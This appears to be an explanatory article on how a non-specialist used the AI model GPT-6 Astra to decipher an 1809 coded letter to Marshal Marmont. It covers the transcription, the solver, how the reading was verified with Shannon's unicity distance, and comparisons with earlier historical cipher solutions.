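Church's two accounts of the run differ slightly. According to Live Science, he wrote on X that he gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and that the job was done six hours later. In his longer write-up, he says the work began with two files, the scanned plate from the army journal and Daniel Tant's partial key. He also gives the time there as "about six hours of model execution time", which doesn't include the time he spent working himself.

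The write-up lists the steps in order, so a reader can follow most of the run.

### From a picture to a list of signs

Astra first cut the plate into its 24 rows, which average about 54 signs each, and read them one at a time. There was no earlier transcription to compare with, so any misreading would carry over into all the later work.

The News International refers to about 1,300 "hand-drawn marks", but Church counts "units", and a two-digit number is one unit of two marks. Anyone reading a row has to see where each unit ends. In Tant's table, 47 is C and 22 is A, so the digits 4722 give CA when split in the middle. A reader who has missed a digit earlier in the row might split them after the 4 instead and get 72, which isn't in the table. The clerk's spacing presumably prevents most such mistakes, but gaps are hard to judge when a sign is only about nineteen pixels across.

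Astra gave every visibly different mark its own provisional label, even when two marks might have been the same sign written slightly differently. This produced 1,320 units and 175 labels. It then merged the duplicate labels, which left 155 signs. The scan is so coarse that the stroke distinguishing two symbols may be only two or three pixels wide.

Starting with too many labels was the safer choice, because a solver can still give two labels the same letter.

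The number of units also fell, from 1,320 to 1,300. Merging labels can't explain this, because it doesn't change the number of marks. Astra may at first have read some two-part symbols as two signs, or mistaken specks on the plate for writing.

In the fourteenth row, the clerk had left the word CONSEQUENT in ordinary letters. But the cipher also uses letters as signs, and in Tant's table a small *n* stands for D, *e* for L and *q* for T. Anyone who applied the table to CONSEQUENT would get D, L, T, L and D, with gaps between them. The ten letters had to stay as they were, and Church lists this among the first things fixed before the search.

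### Adding the partial key

The next input was Tant's table. Putting its 33 letter values into the transcription made about a third of the letter readable and left 865 units blank.

The hard part was finding the table and realizing that it belonged to this letter, since the table's heading names the wrong general. The News International credits the model with making this connection. That may be right, but Church said the work began with both files, so he may have found the table himself and given it to Astra.

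The partial key made the rest of the job much easier, though not mainly by reducing the number of possible keys. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of the 24 letters in Tant's table, there would be about 10²¹⁴ possible keys. Fixing 33 signs leaves about 10¹⁶⁸, which is still far too many to try one by one.

The known letters helped more by giving the unknown ones some context. The solver scored its attempts on runs of three, four and five letters. If the known third of the text is scattered roughly at random, about 70 per cent of three-letter runs and 87 per cent of five-letter runs contain at least one known letter. A program with no known letters has to guess every letter in a run at once, and it can settle on a set of wrong guesses that fit together. With a third of the letters fixed, most wrong guesses soon produce sequences that aren't French.

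The 33 known signs occur about 13 times each on average, compared with about 7 times each for the remaining 122.

However, the table had only one sign for E, which was a serious gap because a French text of this length should have around 200 Es. The clerk almost certainly used several other signs for the letter, and the AI still had to find them.

The table may have helped in another way that Church doesn't count. The word list on the ARCSI page includes *de*, *que*, *les*, *vous* and *général*, the same five words Church gives as examples of the word-signs the run identified. If Astra had the list, it could look for those words and only had to work out which sign stood for each.

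### The search for the missing letters

After Astra finished the transcription, Church had it write a solver, Alexander Antipov (2026) reports in *Историки ждали больше двух веков* ("Historians waited more than two centuries") on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The program used the list of signs, the known values and statistics on how often runs of letters occur in French to propose a letter for each remaining sign.

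Church says the search method was simulated annealing, an established technique. The program makes a small change to the key and scores the resulting text. It keeps changes that improve the score, but it also accepts some that worsen it, less and less often as the search goes on. If it accepted only improvements, the search could get stuck on a mediocre key that no single change would improve.

The French statistics came from Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont's own memoirs. Novels provide plenty of ordinary French but mention far fewer Bavarian towns and army corps than a general's memoirs do. However, a program trained on Marmont's prose might tend to produce text that sounds like him. According to Antipov, Church repeated the search without the memoirs or other texts of the Napoleonic period and got the same reading.

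The search was ordinary computing that any computer could have done once the program was written. Astra's contribution at this stage was to write the program for this cipher, which Church, who had no experience of codebreaking, would have had to learn to do. Some of the six hours may have been spent waiting for the program to finish, but the published figures don't separate this from the time Astra spent reading the plate.

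### Words, double letters and signs with no meaning

The solver had assigned letters to the remaining signs, so it went wrong wherever the clerk had used a sign for a whole word. The next step was to try words for the signs that repeatedly produced errors in otherwise good French. Twenty-nine of them stood for words, and two more stood for a double S.

According to Antipov, some signs were nulls, meaningless signs included only to confuse codebreakers. Nulls are hard to identify with confidence because calling a sign a null is also a convenient way to dismiss one that doesn't fit the proposed reading.

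Church describes a rule that guards against this kind of convenience. When a proposed value made a passage read more smoothly, it had to be checked everywhere else the sign appeared on the plate. It stayed in the key only if it worked in every place, because a guess that fixes one word by accident will usually damage several others.

The rule can't help with a sign that occurs only once, though such a sign may still be easy to read if it falls in the middle of a word with only one possible spelling. Five signs remained in doubt, and The News International explains that each appears just once in the letter. Antipov adds that other readings of these signs could change individual words slightly but not the general meaning.

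### How many signs came from where

The table below gives a rough account, based on Church's figures, of where the 155 values came from. It counts each of Tant's 33 values as one sign, and assumes that none of the five doubtful signs was in Tant's table and that each of the five occurs once.

| Source of the value | Signs | Share of signs | Units in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tant's partial key | 33 | 21% | 435 |
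| The solver and the checks after it | 117 | 75% | 860 |
| Still in doubt | 5 | 3% | 5 |

The middle row includes the 29 word-signs and, if they were not among Tant's 33, the two signs for double S. It also includes the nulls, because identifying a sign as empty is part of the decipherment. The solver did not settle all 117 by itself, since the word-signs were identified in the later tests. Church doesn't make clear whether his ten plain letters are among the 865 units "worked out from the letter", which adds a small uncertainty.

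Church's count of 33 may be too low, because the ARCSI page gives values for 39 different signs. If all 39 occurred in the letter and were usable, the run would have contributed 111 values instead of 117. Either way, Astra started with between a fifth and a quarter of the signs and had to find nearly all the rest.

### What Church did

Church chose the letter. He writes that about a week earlier he had seen a post by Carter Leffen, another non-specialist, who had used Astra to read a German Enigma message from 1941. That led him to Cryptiana and then to Daniel Bourdeau's notes. Bourdeau had stopped because he couldn't find the ciphertext, so progress depended on finding a picture of the letter. Church had one to give the model, so this obstacle was gone before the six hours began.

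A model may have helped him with that search too, and his account of how he found the plate doesn't rule it out. But he decided which cipher was worth trying, and he took another solver's failed attempt as a reason to look further.

Church then wrote the prompt. "Decipher this letter" would have left nearly every decision to the model, while a page of instructions about transcription, French statistics and word-signs would have given it much of the method. Church told AFP that he had needed to learn very little about codebreaking, which makes detailed instructions less likely. But he could have asked another chatbot for a plan and included it, so his inexperience doesn't prove that the prompt was short.

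He told Live Science that he "didn't believe" the result at first, adding that everyone has seen a model "claim something outrageous". According to the AFP report in The Straits Times, he spent some evenings going over the solution and then took it to Satoshi Tomokiyo for an expert check.

These evenings are the main reason "one prompt, six hours" is a misleading description of the whole project. If Church spent three evenings on the solution, at three hours each, he worked longer than the model did. But he was checking a finished solution, which is much easier than producing one.

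Some of what looks like checking may have been part of producing the decipherment. Antipov writes that Church had the model write the solver, and that Church later repeated the search with different texts. If Church asked for these things in separate messages, then "one prompt" describes only how the work started, and he continued to direct it afterwards. But a reporter might also write "Church repeated the search" if Astra did so on its own initiative. Church's list of steps doesn't settle the matter. He writes that Astra cut up the plate, read the signs and sorted them, but he writes only that the word-signs "were tested", without saying who tested them.

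The accounts are easiest to reconcile if one prompt and one picture started a long run in which Astra did nearly all the transcription and codebreaking. Church would then have spent several evenings examining the result, perhaps asking for more tests. About a week passed between the Enigma post and the write-up.

Other people had done part of the work long before. Astra had a text to read only because of Vilcoq's plate, and the work would probably have taken longer than six hours without Tant's table.

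### Six hours compared with weeks

AFP suggests that the task could have taken weeks without digital tools, but it doesn't say who made that estimate or how. The estimate seems reasonable. Three forty-hour weeks, for example, would be 120 hours, twenty times the six hours Astra took.

Most of that time would be spent searching for the key. At ten seconds a sign, a person could copy all 1,300 signs in under four hours, although sorting out the doubtful ones would take longer. The search is slower because the codebreaker has to try a value, check how it changes the other words throughout the letter, and undo it if it fails. One full pass over the unknown signs by hand means looking at 865 places on the plate, and a codebreaker would need many passes.

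AFP, however, was comparing the AI with a person using pencil and paper. Codebreakers had used software to solve ciphers for years before general-purpose AI models could write it. An experienced codebreaker with good software might have needed much less than several weeks, at least once the transcription was ready. According to Antipov, Church himself thinks a qualified specialist could have solved the cipher decades ago.

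"What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told AFP. This helped with the slow part of the work. Astra could recheck the same blurred symbol many times, without the boredom that might lead a person to settle for a reading that was probably good enough, and could continue while Church was at work or asleep.

Astra's combination of skills probably mattered as much as its persistence, especially for a user who had none of the specialist skills himself. A patient person who couldn't program or didn't know French would have got stuck. Church similarly says in the write-up that transcription and codebreaking "ran as one workflow". When a value looked wrong, Astra could recheck the plate to see whether it had misread the sign. A codebreaker working from somebody else's transcription would often have to trust it, or write to the transcriber and wait for an answer.

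### What the published account leaves open

The News International reports that Church has released his transcriptions, decipherment tables and scripts, and Church says the download includes a script that regenerates the reading. Other people can use these files to check the solution sign by sign, but not to work out who did what in the six hours, because a script that applies a finished key produces the same text however the key was found.

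An outsider would need the exact prompt and the full log of the run, including any later messages from Church, to judge how independently Astra worked. Neither is on The News International's list. The log would also show how many times Astra tried a wrong approach and whether it noticed by itself.

The published steps suggest that either Astra could search the web or Church supplied more than one image. Astra used Tant's table and texts by Hugo, Dumas and Marmont, and a model is unlikely to have written out enough of those books from memory to build the statistics. All of these sources are easy to find online. If Astra fetched them itself, "one prompt and one image" could be literally true, and finding the partial key would be one of its more impressive steps. If Church supplied them, he did more of the preparation than his post on X suggests.

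The news reports also don't make clear whether this was his first attempt. He may have tried other prompts or ciphers before this run succeeded, and a success on the first try would be stronger evidence of what Astra can reliably do than the best of ten attempts. Neither AFP nor The News International gives the cost of the run, so it is hard to say how cheaply someone could decipher another archived letter this way.

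## How do we know that the reading is right?

Church had no codebreaking experience when Astra gave him a French text, so he bases his case for it on a test that anyone can apply. He told Live Science that the solution is "mechanically testable", with "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output". The News International goes further and states that a wrong key cannot produce such a text.

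A key that is wrong for most signs will produce gibberish, but one that is right for 150 signs and wrong for five rare ones will produce good French with a few odd letters, and the text will still place the right armies in the right towns. Church's argument is therefore very strong support for the reading of the letter as a whole, but much weaker support for the reading of any single word.

Daniel Tant's partial key, on the ARCSI page, shows how the test works. In it, 79 stands for R, so *marche* ("march") is 12 22 79 47 73 35. A codebreaker who took 79 for N would read *manche* ("sleeve"), which is a real word. But the same mistake would turn *ordre* ("order"), 42 79 81 79 35, into *ondne* and *armée* ("army") into *anmée*, and neither is a word. Each sign occurs between eight and nine times on average in Eugène's letter, so most wrong values would visibly garble a word somewhere.

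### Which solutions can other people check?

Benedek Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* sorts ciphers by how easily other people can confirm or refute a claimed solution, rather than by how the ciphers work. Láng prefers "confirm" to "prove" because a solution that looks certain today may later turn out to be partly wrong.

Simple substitution ciphers are at the safe end of Láng's scale. Once a codebreaker publishes the key, anyone can apply it to a different part of the text and see whether the result makes sense. Claims like the "Bible Code" are at the other end. The journalist Michael Drosnin searched the Hebrew Bible for names spelled by evenly spaced letters, but a searcher who can pick any spacing will always find something. Láng points out that every third letter of GENERALIZATION spells NAZI.

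Codes, whose signs stand for whole words, fall in between. The solver has to choose a word that fits the meaning of the message, then use that word as evidence for the meaning. One or two signs may never be solved.

The reading of most of Eugène's letter is fairly secure, because most of its signs stand for single letters. The 29 signs for whole words are more like a code and so less certain, though French grammar limits them a good deal. A sign for *les*, for instance, must have a plural after it. Other words on the ARCSI list are harder to tell apart. *Dans* and *en* can both mean "in", so confusing them would hardly matter. *Par* ("by") and *pour* ("for") also fit many of the same places, but confusing them could change the meaning of a sentence.

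Láng also asks whether only the discoverer can apply a proposed key. Others can apply Church's, because his download includes a script that regenerates the French text from the transcription.

One difficulty in applying Láng's test here is that Church's solver fitted its key to the whole letter at once, leaving no unused text to test the key on. With 155 adjustable values, a program might conceivably produce some sort of French from signs that meant something else.

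The solver scored only short runs of letters, so completing a sentence or putting the Bavarians in Munich didn't raise a key's score. The sense the text makes over longer stretches is therefore partly independent evidence that the reading is right, although the later step of finding the word-signs did depend on it. The other check is to compare the amount of freedom in the key with the length of the text.

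### Shannon's unicity distance

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, introduced a measure for this in the late 1940s. The unicity distance is the length of ciphertext beyond which only one key should give sensible text:

unicity distance = log₂(number of possible keys) ÷ redundancy per letter

The top half measures the freedom in the key, in bits. One bit is one yes-or-no choice. If each of the 155 signs can stand for any of the 24 letters in Tant's table, there are 24¹⁵⁵ possible keys, and

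155 × log₂ 24 = 155 × 4.585 ≈ 711 bits.

Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. If all 24 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry 4.585 bits of information. But someone who knows French can often guess the next letter, and a letter of real French carries only about 1.3 bits. The difference of about 3.3 bits is the redundancy, so

711 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 215 signs.

A redundancy of 3.3 bits per letter is close to a factor of ten, so each extra letter eliminates about nine in ten of the remaining wrong keys. There are about 10²¹⁴ possible keys, so about one remains after roughly 215 letters.

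Eugène's letter has about 1,300 signs, six times as many as the formula requires. On the same assumptions, the expected number of wrong keys that would turn all 1,300 into sensible French is about 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁷. That figure is not literal, but it means that luck is not a serious explanation for the text as a whole and that any mistakes must have another cause.

The calculation suggests that there is one right key but doesn't help find it among the 10²¹⁴ possible keys, so it is useful only for checking a finished reading.

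### How far the assumptions matter

Shannon's formula depends on inputs that somebody has to choose, so Láng goes a little too far in calling it an "entirely objective measure" of a solution's reliability. For example, the count of 24 letters comes from Tant's table, which has no values for W and X, although Eugène could hardly have mentioned the Saxons without an X. Using all 26 letters raises both the numerator and the denominator and gives 214 signs, so the choice makes no difference here.

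Other assumptions matter more. The solver could treat a sign as a whole word, which gave it more freedom than the basic calculation allows. Astra also had to identify many doubtful marks on a poor scan, and each one that can be read in two ways adds one bit of freedom. The table below shows the unicity distance under assumptions much more generous to a false solution. The figures that allow signs for whole words are rough, because the redundancy would change too.

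| Assumption | Freedom in the key (bits) | Redundancy per sign (bits) | Signs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 signs, 24 letters | 711 | 3.3 | 215 |
| The same, with Tant's 33 values certain | 559 | 3.3 | 170 |
| Any sign may stand for any of 1,000 letters and words | 1,545 | 3.3 | 470 |
| Every mark on the plate can be read in two ways | 711 | 2.3 | 310 |
| Both of the last two | 1,545 | 2.3 | 670 |

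Even the last row requires only about half the signs in the letter, and its assumptions are far too pessimistic. No scan of a real letter leaves every mark in doubt, and the word-signs that Church gives as examples are all on the ARCSI list, which has only 29 entries.

The calculation may also overstate how predictable the letter is. The figure of 1.3 bits per letter suits ordinary prose, but Eugène's letter is full of German and Polish names, which are harder to guess. If each letter carried 2 bits, the redundancy would fall to about 2.6 and the distance would rise to about 275, which is still only a little over five of the 24 rows.

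### Why rare signs are less certain

A text can pass Shannon's test and still be badly solved. Láng's example is a 340-character coded message from the Zodiac Killer, an American murderer who sent ciphers to the press. A well-known historian of cryptography proposed a solution for the first half, which has about 170 characters and nearly 100 different signs. Other specialists rejected the solution because hardly any sign occurred often enough to test.

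Yet by the formula above, a cipher with 100 signs for the 26 letters of English needs only about 140 characters. The rejected solution had 170, so it would have passed. This is because Shannon's calculation assumes that a wrong key produces random letters. A key that differs from the right one in a single rare sign produces nearly the same text, and length alone doesn't rule it out.

In late 2020, David Oranchak and his collaborators presented a later solution that covered the whole message. Other people tested it and got similar results, the FBI confirmed it, and specialists accepted it almost at once. Solutions to shorter texts are even harder to settle. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported a solution to the two-line Cyphral Distich, but a reader of Schneier's blog questioned it.

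How often each sign occurs therefore matters as much as the total length. In the rejected Zodiac solution, each sign occurred less than twice on average, compared with more than eight times in the letter to Marmont.

The same factor of ten gives a rough idea of how quickly repetition rules out wrong readings. Suppose that only one sign is unknown and all the others have been read correctly. The unknown sign could stand for any of 23 wrong letters of the alphabet, and about one in ten of them will still make passable French in any one place. If the sign occurs once, two or three wrong letters should fit. If it occurs twice, a wrong letter has to fit in both places, and the expected number that do drops to about 0.2. With three occurrences it is about 0.02, and with eight it is less than one in a million.

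This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, since a reader can see the letters on both sides of the gap and knows what the sentence is about. In *gén?ral*, for example, only one letter fits. Still, the estimate explains why each of the five signs that Church left open occurs only once. It also suggests that signs occurring only twice are worth checking again. If there were ten of these, about two might still have wrong values even after every occurrence had been checked, as Church's rule requires.

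Those five signs make up less than half a per cent of the text and can affect five words at most. The list of armies doesn't depend on them.

### What other documents confirm

Tant's partial key predates Church's work and was made independently of it. The finished key agrees with Tant's, but that alone is weak evidence that the reading is right. Church took Tant's 33 values "as given" and had the solver work around them, so the two keys could not have disagreed.

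The better evidence is that the solver found values for the other signs that turn the text around the letters fixed by his table into French. If the table had belonged to a different cipher, a third of the letters would have been wrong from the start, and no choice of values for the other signs could have corrected them.

A harder test would be to run the search from scratch, without Tant's 33 values, and see how many it recovers. A program guessing at random would have about one chance in 10⁴⁵ of getting them all. The test would also show whether Tant had made any mistakes, which Church's method could have carried into the solution. Any mistakes should be noticeable anyway, because Tant's signs are mostly common and a wrong value would misspell many words.

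Tant probably copied his values from a surviving table, which would make them a separate historical source. If he instead worked them out from Vilcoq's plate, they are another person's partial solution of the same letter, which is still useful but less so.

The match with the list of armies in Napoleon's published correspondence also supports the reading, because a wrong key would be unlikely to produce that list. It does not show whether the figures were true, since Eugène could have copied inflated ones.

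The match would be stronger evidence if Astra had never seen Napoleon's version. Ammon News's *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model cross-referenced historical records, but not at what stage. If Astra had access to the printed list while deciding between two readings of a blurred sign, it may have chosen the one that agreed with Napoleon.

Tant's values limit how much this could have helped a false reading, because they fix about one letter in three before the search begins. Three or four of the 11 letters in "Poniatowski" would typically be fixed in advance, and they would all have to match by chance if the name weren't really there. The odds against that are thousands to one for a single name. The letter names half a dozen commanders and even more towns, so Astra can't have added the whole list from history books. At most, it could have corrected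 the spelling of a name.

### The date

The date had to be worked out separately because the 1969 reproduction gives the wrong one. The opening line, in uncoded French, dates Eugène's earlier letters to the 8th, 14th and 20th "courant" (of the current month), but does not give the month or the year.

The decoded text rules out 1807, the year in Cryptiana's original entry. It refers to Masséna as Duke of Rivoli and Davout as Duke of Auerstedt, titles Napoleon gave them only in 1808. It also describes war with Austria as still to come, so it must have been written before 10 April 1809, when the Austrians invaded Bavaria. Napoleon's order to send Marmont exactly this information points to March 1809.

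The News International reports that Church also used neighbouring letters to fix the date, which he places in the two weeks before the invasion. Taken literally and combined with "courant", that leaves only 27 to 31 March. Outside Church's work, the heading "1809" on Tant's sheet also supports the year.

This evidence supports the letter's historical context more than it supports the key. If Church had misread a dozen signs, the dukes' titles and the date could still be the same. But a largely false reading would be unlikely to agree with a plain-text opening line, a printed order and the heading on someone else's table.

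### Tomokiyo's check and the public files

Church consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo to verify the solution, according to the AFP report carried by The Straits Times, and Tomokiyo's list now marks the letter as solved. His opinion matters because he has solved difficult historical ciphers himself and knows what false solutions tend to look like. He also had no obvious reason to be generous, since he told AFP that he had "mixed feelings" about how easily AI seemed to have solved such problems.

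It is less clear what he checked. He may have compared signs on the plate with Church's table, or he may have read the French, looked at the key and found both convincing. Either check would justify marking the entry as solved, but only the first would likely catch a misread symbol in the nineteenth row.

Other people can do the detailed work themselves with the files Church has published. Running the script is the easiest check and the least informative. It shows that the transcription and key produce the French text, but it does not detect mistakes in the transcription.

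The transcription is the part that most needs an independent check. Astra went back to the plate to test each value, which is a sensible way to catch errors but can also introduce them. A reader who expects an R will tend to see one in a blur, and a model may likewise read a blurred sign as the letter that would complete the word. Merging the 175 provisional labels into 155 signs could also have introduced errors. If two different symbols ended up under one label, the text would contain wrong letters that look like the clerk's spelling mistakes.

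The troop numbers are fairly safe from such errors. Eugène's clerk presumably spelled them out, because readers would have confused figures with the cipher's own numbers, and no single wrong letter can turn *trente* (30) into *quarante* (40) or *soixante* (60). Small words are less safe, because one misread sign can change *notre armée* ("our army") into *votre armée* ("your army"), and both would make sense in a letter from one commander to another.

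Someone who has not seen the French could check the reading by transcribing the plate again and then applying Church's key. Differences between the two transcriptions would show which words are doubtful and give an error rate, which no news report of the solution includes. A new search on the second transcription, without Tant's values, would also test the key.

The News International, Live Science and AFP don't mention anyone who has done either, or anyone who has compared the reading with the original manuscript. Church worked from the 1969 plate, and rerunning the decipherment can't recover strokes lost in the printing or the scan. To recover those, somebody will have to find the sheet that Vilcoq reproduced.

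## How were old ciphers read before general-purpose AI models could do it?

The first step in reading an old cipher has always been finding the document, and sometimes this step takes the longest. Archives hold many undeciphered letters, often under vague labels such as "unknown writing". Waldispühl and Kopal, in *Decipherment of a German encrypted letter sent from Sigismund Heusner von Wandersleben*, suggest searching catalogues for such phrases, though they think asking an experienced archivist works better.

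Several people usually shared the work. *The DECRYPT Project*, Megyesi's summary of a large research project on historical ciphers, divides it into four stages. Somebody photographs and catalogues the document. Philologists, who specialize in old texts and handwriting, transcribe it, sometimes with image-reading software. Codebreakers work out the type of cipher and run a solver. Historians and linguists then correct the plaintext, translate it and explain what it means. The stages overlap because an impossible word in the plaintext often shows that somebody misread a sign.

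Transcription could take up much of the time needed to read an old cipher. Transcribing the Copiale cipher, a 105-page German manuscript from the eighteenth century, took about 35 minutes a page once the researchers had worked out which signs it contained, according to Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026). At that rate, the whole book would take just over 60 hours.

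The free codebreaking program CrypTool 2 already used simulated annealing, a search method that helped to solve the letters of Mary, Queen of Scots (Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi, 2026, *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment*). Church reports that the same method was used on the Marmont letter. But such a program needs a decent transcription and the right assumption about the type of cipher, and somebody has to recognize a half-correct result.

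### Charles V's letter of 1547

On 22 February 1547, the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V wrote to Jean de Saint-Mauris, his ambassador in France. The letter ended up in a public library in Nancy, where the catalogue listed it under the wrong date. Cécile Pierrot, a cryptographer in the city, heard about it from acquaintances and tracked it down two years later.

In *Deciphering Charles Quint*, Pierrot, Desenclos and colleagues counted 1,767 signs in the letter, 125 of them different. The letter is longer than Eugène's and uses fewer different signs, so by these counts it looks easier to decipher. The team at first expected modern methods to be more than enough for its three pages.

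They gave every sign a name, such as *huit* or *mont*, and wrote small programs to count the signs and look for repeats. One run of eleven signs occurred twice, which suggested a repeated word or phrase. They guessed that two shorter repeats might be *royaumes* ("kingdoms") and *écuries* ("stables"), but this didn't help them read the rest. They correctly identified the sign for S and some pairs of signs that stood for the same letter, but got no further.

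Most of the vowels in the text weren't written as separate signs. When a vowel followed a consonant, the clerk wrote both as one sign, with a dot or dash to show which vowel it was. For instance, a dot underneath meant A, and a dot on top meant I. The team had been looking for separate vowel signs.

A wrong idea of how the cipher worked held the team back, not the letter's length. By Shannon's formula, a text of about 380 signs should be enough to leave only one sensible solution, even if each of the 125 different signs could stand for any of a thousand letters, syllables and words. The team had more than four times as many.

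A library in Besançon had some of the ambassador's correspondence from two years earlier, in almost the same cipher, with the plaintext written in the margins. These letters gave the team most of the key. Some of the signs for people were still unexplained, so the team used the history of the period to identify them. One sign stood for a king who had just died, which pointed to Henry VIII of England, who had died that January. Another turned out to mean the abbot of Longpont, whose negotiations the ambassador had mentioned in a letter of 6 February.

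The team then compared their key with two earlier reconstructions. Franz Stix had published one in the 1930s, based on letters in Vienna, and Satoshi Tomokiyo, who later checked Church's solution, had made another from a letter in Madrid. Much of the key had therefore been in print for more than eighty years, but somebody still had to connect it with the right document, as with Tant's table for the Marmont letter.

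Live Science's *Emperor king's top secret assassination letter finally decrypted after 500 years* says the work took more than six months and ended with a press conference on 23 November 2022. It wrongly states that each symbol represented a whole word, when most stood for a letter or for a consonant and its vowel. The headline refers to a rumour, reported by Charles, that Piero Strozzi, an Italian in French service, was planning to kill him. Otherwise the letter mainly confirmed what historians already knew, as Pierrot and colleagues readily admit, and they learned more from it about the Emperor's ciphers than about his politics.

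### Perwich's letter of 1670

William Perwich wrote to Lord Arlington, the English secretary of state, from the court of Louis XIV on 9 April 1670. He used a transposition cipher, which keeps the letters of the message but changes their order. In *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, Selman describes publishing the message as a challenge on the website of Britain's National Archives on 4 August 2025. In late September she received two correct solutions, one from Matthew Brown, who had worked alone, and one from George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Tomokiyo, who had also deciphered Mary's letters.

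The solvers counted the letters and found that nearly all of them appeared about as often as they normally do in English, as expected if Perwich had only rearranged them. The exception was Q, which appeared eight times, six of them near the right-hand edge. The solvers concluded that Perwich had probably filled up his lines with meaningless letters.

The three used software they had written themselves, along with a lot of manual work. Some of the manual work was needed because Perwich had accidentally left out a couple of letters. In a cipher that depends on each letter's position, a missing letter can put many others in the wrong place. A person who sees nearly correct English can guess what happened, but a program written for an error-free grid may give the right arrangement a poor score.

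Two independent solutions are better evidence than one. Selman could also compare them with a report by the Venetian ambassador, who had passed on the same court gossip on the same day. Napoleon's printed order provides a similar outside check for the Marmont letter, but the press reports mention no second solution.

Perwich had also replaced names with numbers, using two for each person or place, and the solvers couldn't tell from the letter alone which names the numbers stood for. Selman tentatively reads 60 and 61 as the King and 97 as the Dutch because those readings suit the politics of 1670.

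### The Wandersleben letter of 1637

Sigismund Heusner von Wandersleben's letter to the Swedish chancellor Axel Oxenstierna is closer to Eugène's in design. It uses 85 numbers for the letters of the alphabet and other numbers for names and words. The rest of the letter is in ordinary German, and the writer switches between German and cipher mid-sentence.

The linguist Waldispühl and the cryptologist Kopal alternated between software and manual work. Transkribus, a handwriting-recognition program, transcribed the letter, and they corrected its mistakes in the numbers. CrypTool 2 then searched for the key and, after several restarts, produced some partly correct words. They improved the result by hand and ran the search again. Then they put the deciphered passages back into the surrounding German text and read it all closely. In a phrase about master and servant, for example, the program had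 produced KNECIT. A German reader would recognize this as *Knecht* ("servant"), so the sign deciphered as I actually stood for H.

They had also planned to build a dictionary of Wandersleben's spellings from his 13 other surviving letters, but these contained only about 4,000 words, which were too few.

The two researchers eventually worked out the whole alphabet, but not the code numbers for names. Wandersleben writes, for example, that he has withdrawn to "164", a place they could not identify. The researchers searched Swedish and Hessian records for the original key without success.

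### DECRYPT and the Borg cipher

Much of this software came from DECRYPT, a project that the Swedish Research Council funded from 2018 to 2024 with 29.5 million kronor, or roughly three million euros. Its members wanted to replace one-off efforts with shared tools. They collected more than 8,000 ciphertexts and keys in a public database called DECODE, compiled statistics on historical languages for use in solvers, and added new codebreaking programs to CrypTool. Megyesi describes a study of over 1,600 keys from ten European countries, which found that keys became larger and more secure between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries.

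According to the University of Oslo, the researchers also received more than 400 coded postcards from a private collector, including some love letters. They had read only the first couple of lines of one from 1908, in which a German man addresses his "Miezefrau", or "kitty wife".

Near the end of the project, Megyesi judged that software made too many transcription mistakes, especially when deciding where one sign ended and the next began. She found that people still had to check the plaintext and often had to identify the type of cipher too. Her group has continued the work in a new project, which Stockholm University's *DESCRYPT* describes as also covering rare and undeciphered writing systems.

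Transcription tools have improved since. In the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, Lasry describes a program that marks each sign's position on the page and shows it beside the transcription, so that a person can correct it quickly. For an unfamiliar cipher, the user first marks about 1,500 signs by hand to train the program. That works well for a long manuscript, but Eugène's entire letter has only 1,300 signs. Lasry has also trained more general versions that don't require this step. They find 90 to 95 per cent of the signs in a cipher they were not trained on, but are less reliable at identifying which signs are the same.

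One of his test cases was the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century Latin book of medical recipes. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI developed in Sweden decodes historical ciphers*, reports that a tool from Megyesi's group deciphered it in 28 minutes, a job that used to take researchers weeks. The manuscript has 408 pages, according to *Decipherment of Historical Manuscript Images* (2018), so the tool would have had to read more than 14 pages a minute to finish it in that time. The 28 minutes probably refers to a sample from which the tool could work out the key.

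The neural network in Aldarrab and May's *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (2020) needed only the first 256 characters of the Borg and did not need the language, Latin, to be specified. *ALICE* (2025) describes a newer network that got 2.8 per cent of the characters wrong in a passage of the same length, or about seven letters, compared with 4.1 per cent for an earlier one. Unlike Astra, which read the plate, neither network read the manuscript's handwriting. For the 2025 test, the researchers re-enciphered the known Latin text, so the network worked from a perfect transcription.

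Aldarrab had already deciphered the Borg cipher automatically in 2017, so these later results measure speed and accuracy on a text whose solution was available for comparison.

### ChatGPT and the postcards

Antal and colleagues came closest to what Church did, because they gave pictures of coded documents to a general-purpose model. They started from a public collection of 988 postcards, mostly from the early twentieth century. Of the 1,010 images that contained coded text, 836 used substitution ciphers, usually simple ones.

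They selected postcards of several types and tested two OpenAI models on them. GPT-4o, an older model, answered without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-5.2, then the company's leading model, could reason at length and use tools such as image editing.

| Postcard | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in alphabetical order (A is 1, B is 2) | Many transcription errors, a few words right | Nearly all correct |
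| Pigpen, a cipher of angular shapes taken from a grid | Wrong transcription | Correct plaintext, with hints and the key |
| Mixed letters, numbers and symbols | No usable transcription | Partial transcription, five words deciphered |
| Ordinary letters written in columns | Mostly right, except for the rotated part | Almost perfect |
| Letters stretched until they are hard to recognize | Failed | Correct after several rounds of help |

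GPT-5.2 was clearly better, but it struggled when the key was unfamiliar. On the pigpen postcard, it did well when the researchers supplied the key as a picture. It also found the right version online after trying a wrong one. It failed when they asked it to work out the key by trying possibilities. On the mixed postcard, it misread some of the handwritten numbers, taking 4 for 7 and 3 for 9. The researchers thought a person could get the rest of the message from the five words it deciphered.

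It was also slow, taking 15 to 25 minutes to give a first answer on the pigpen postcard and often half an hour or more for later ones. Some runs hit the model's limits before finishing.

The paper gives worked examples but no success rate, so it doesn't show how many of the 836 substitution postcards GPT-5.2 would have solved. It does give some idea of what general models could do before Astra. GPT-5.2 had trouble with a simple substitution cipher, and Eugène's cipher was much harder. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-5.2, though, because Astra had a third of Eugène's text from Tant's table, while GPT-5.2 had no partial key for the mixed postcard.

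### A network that learned one large key

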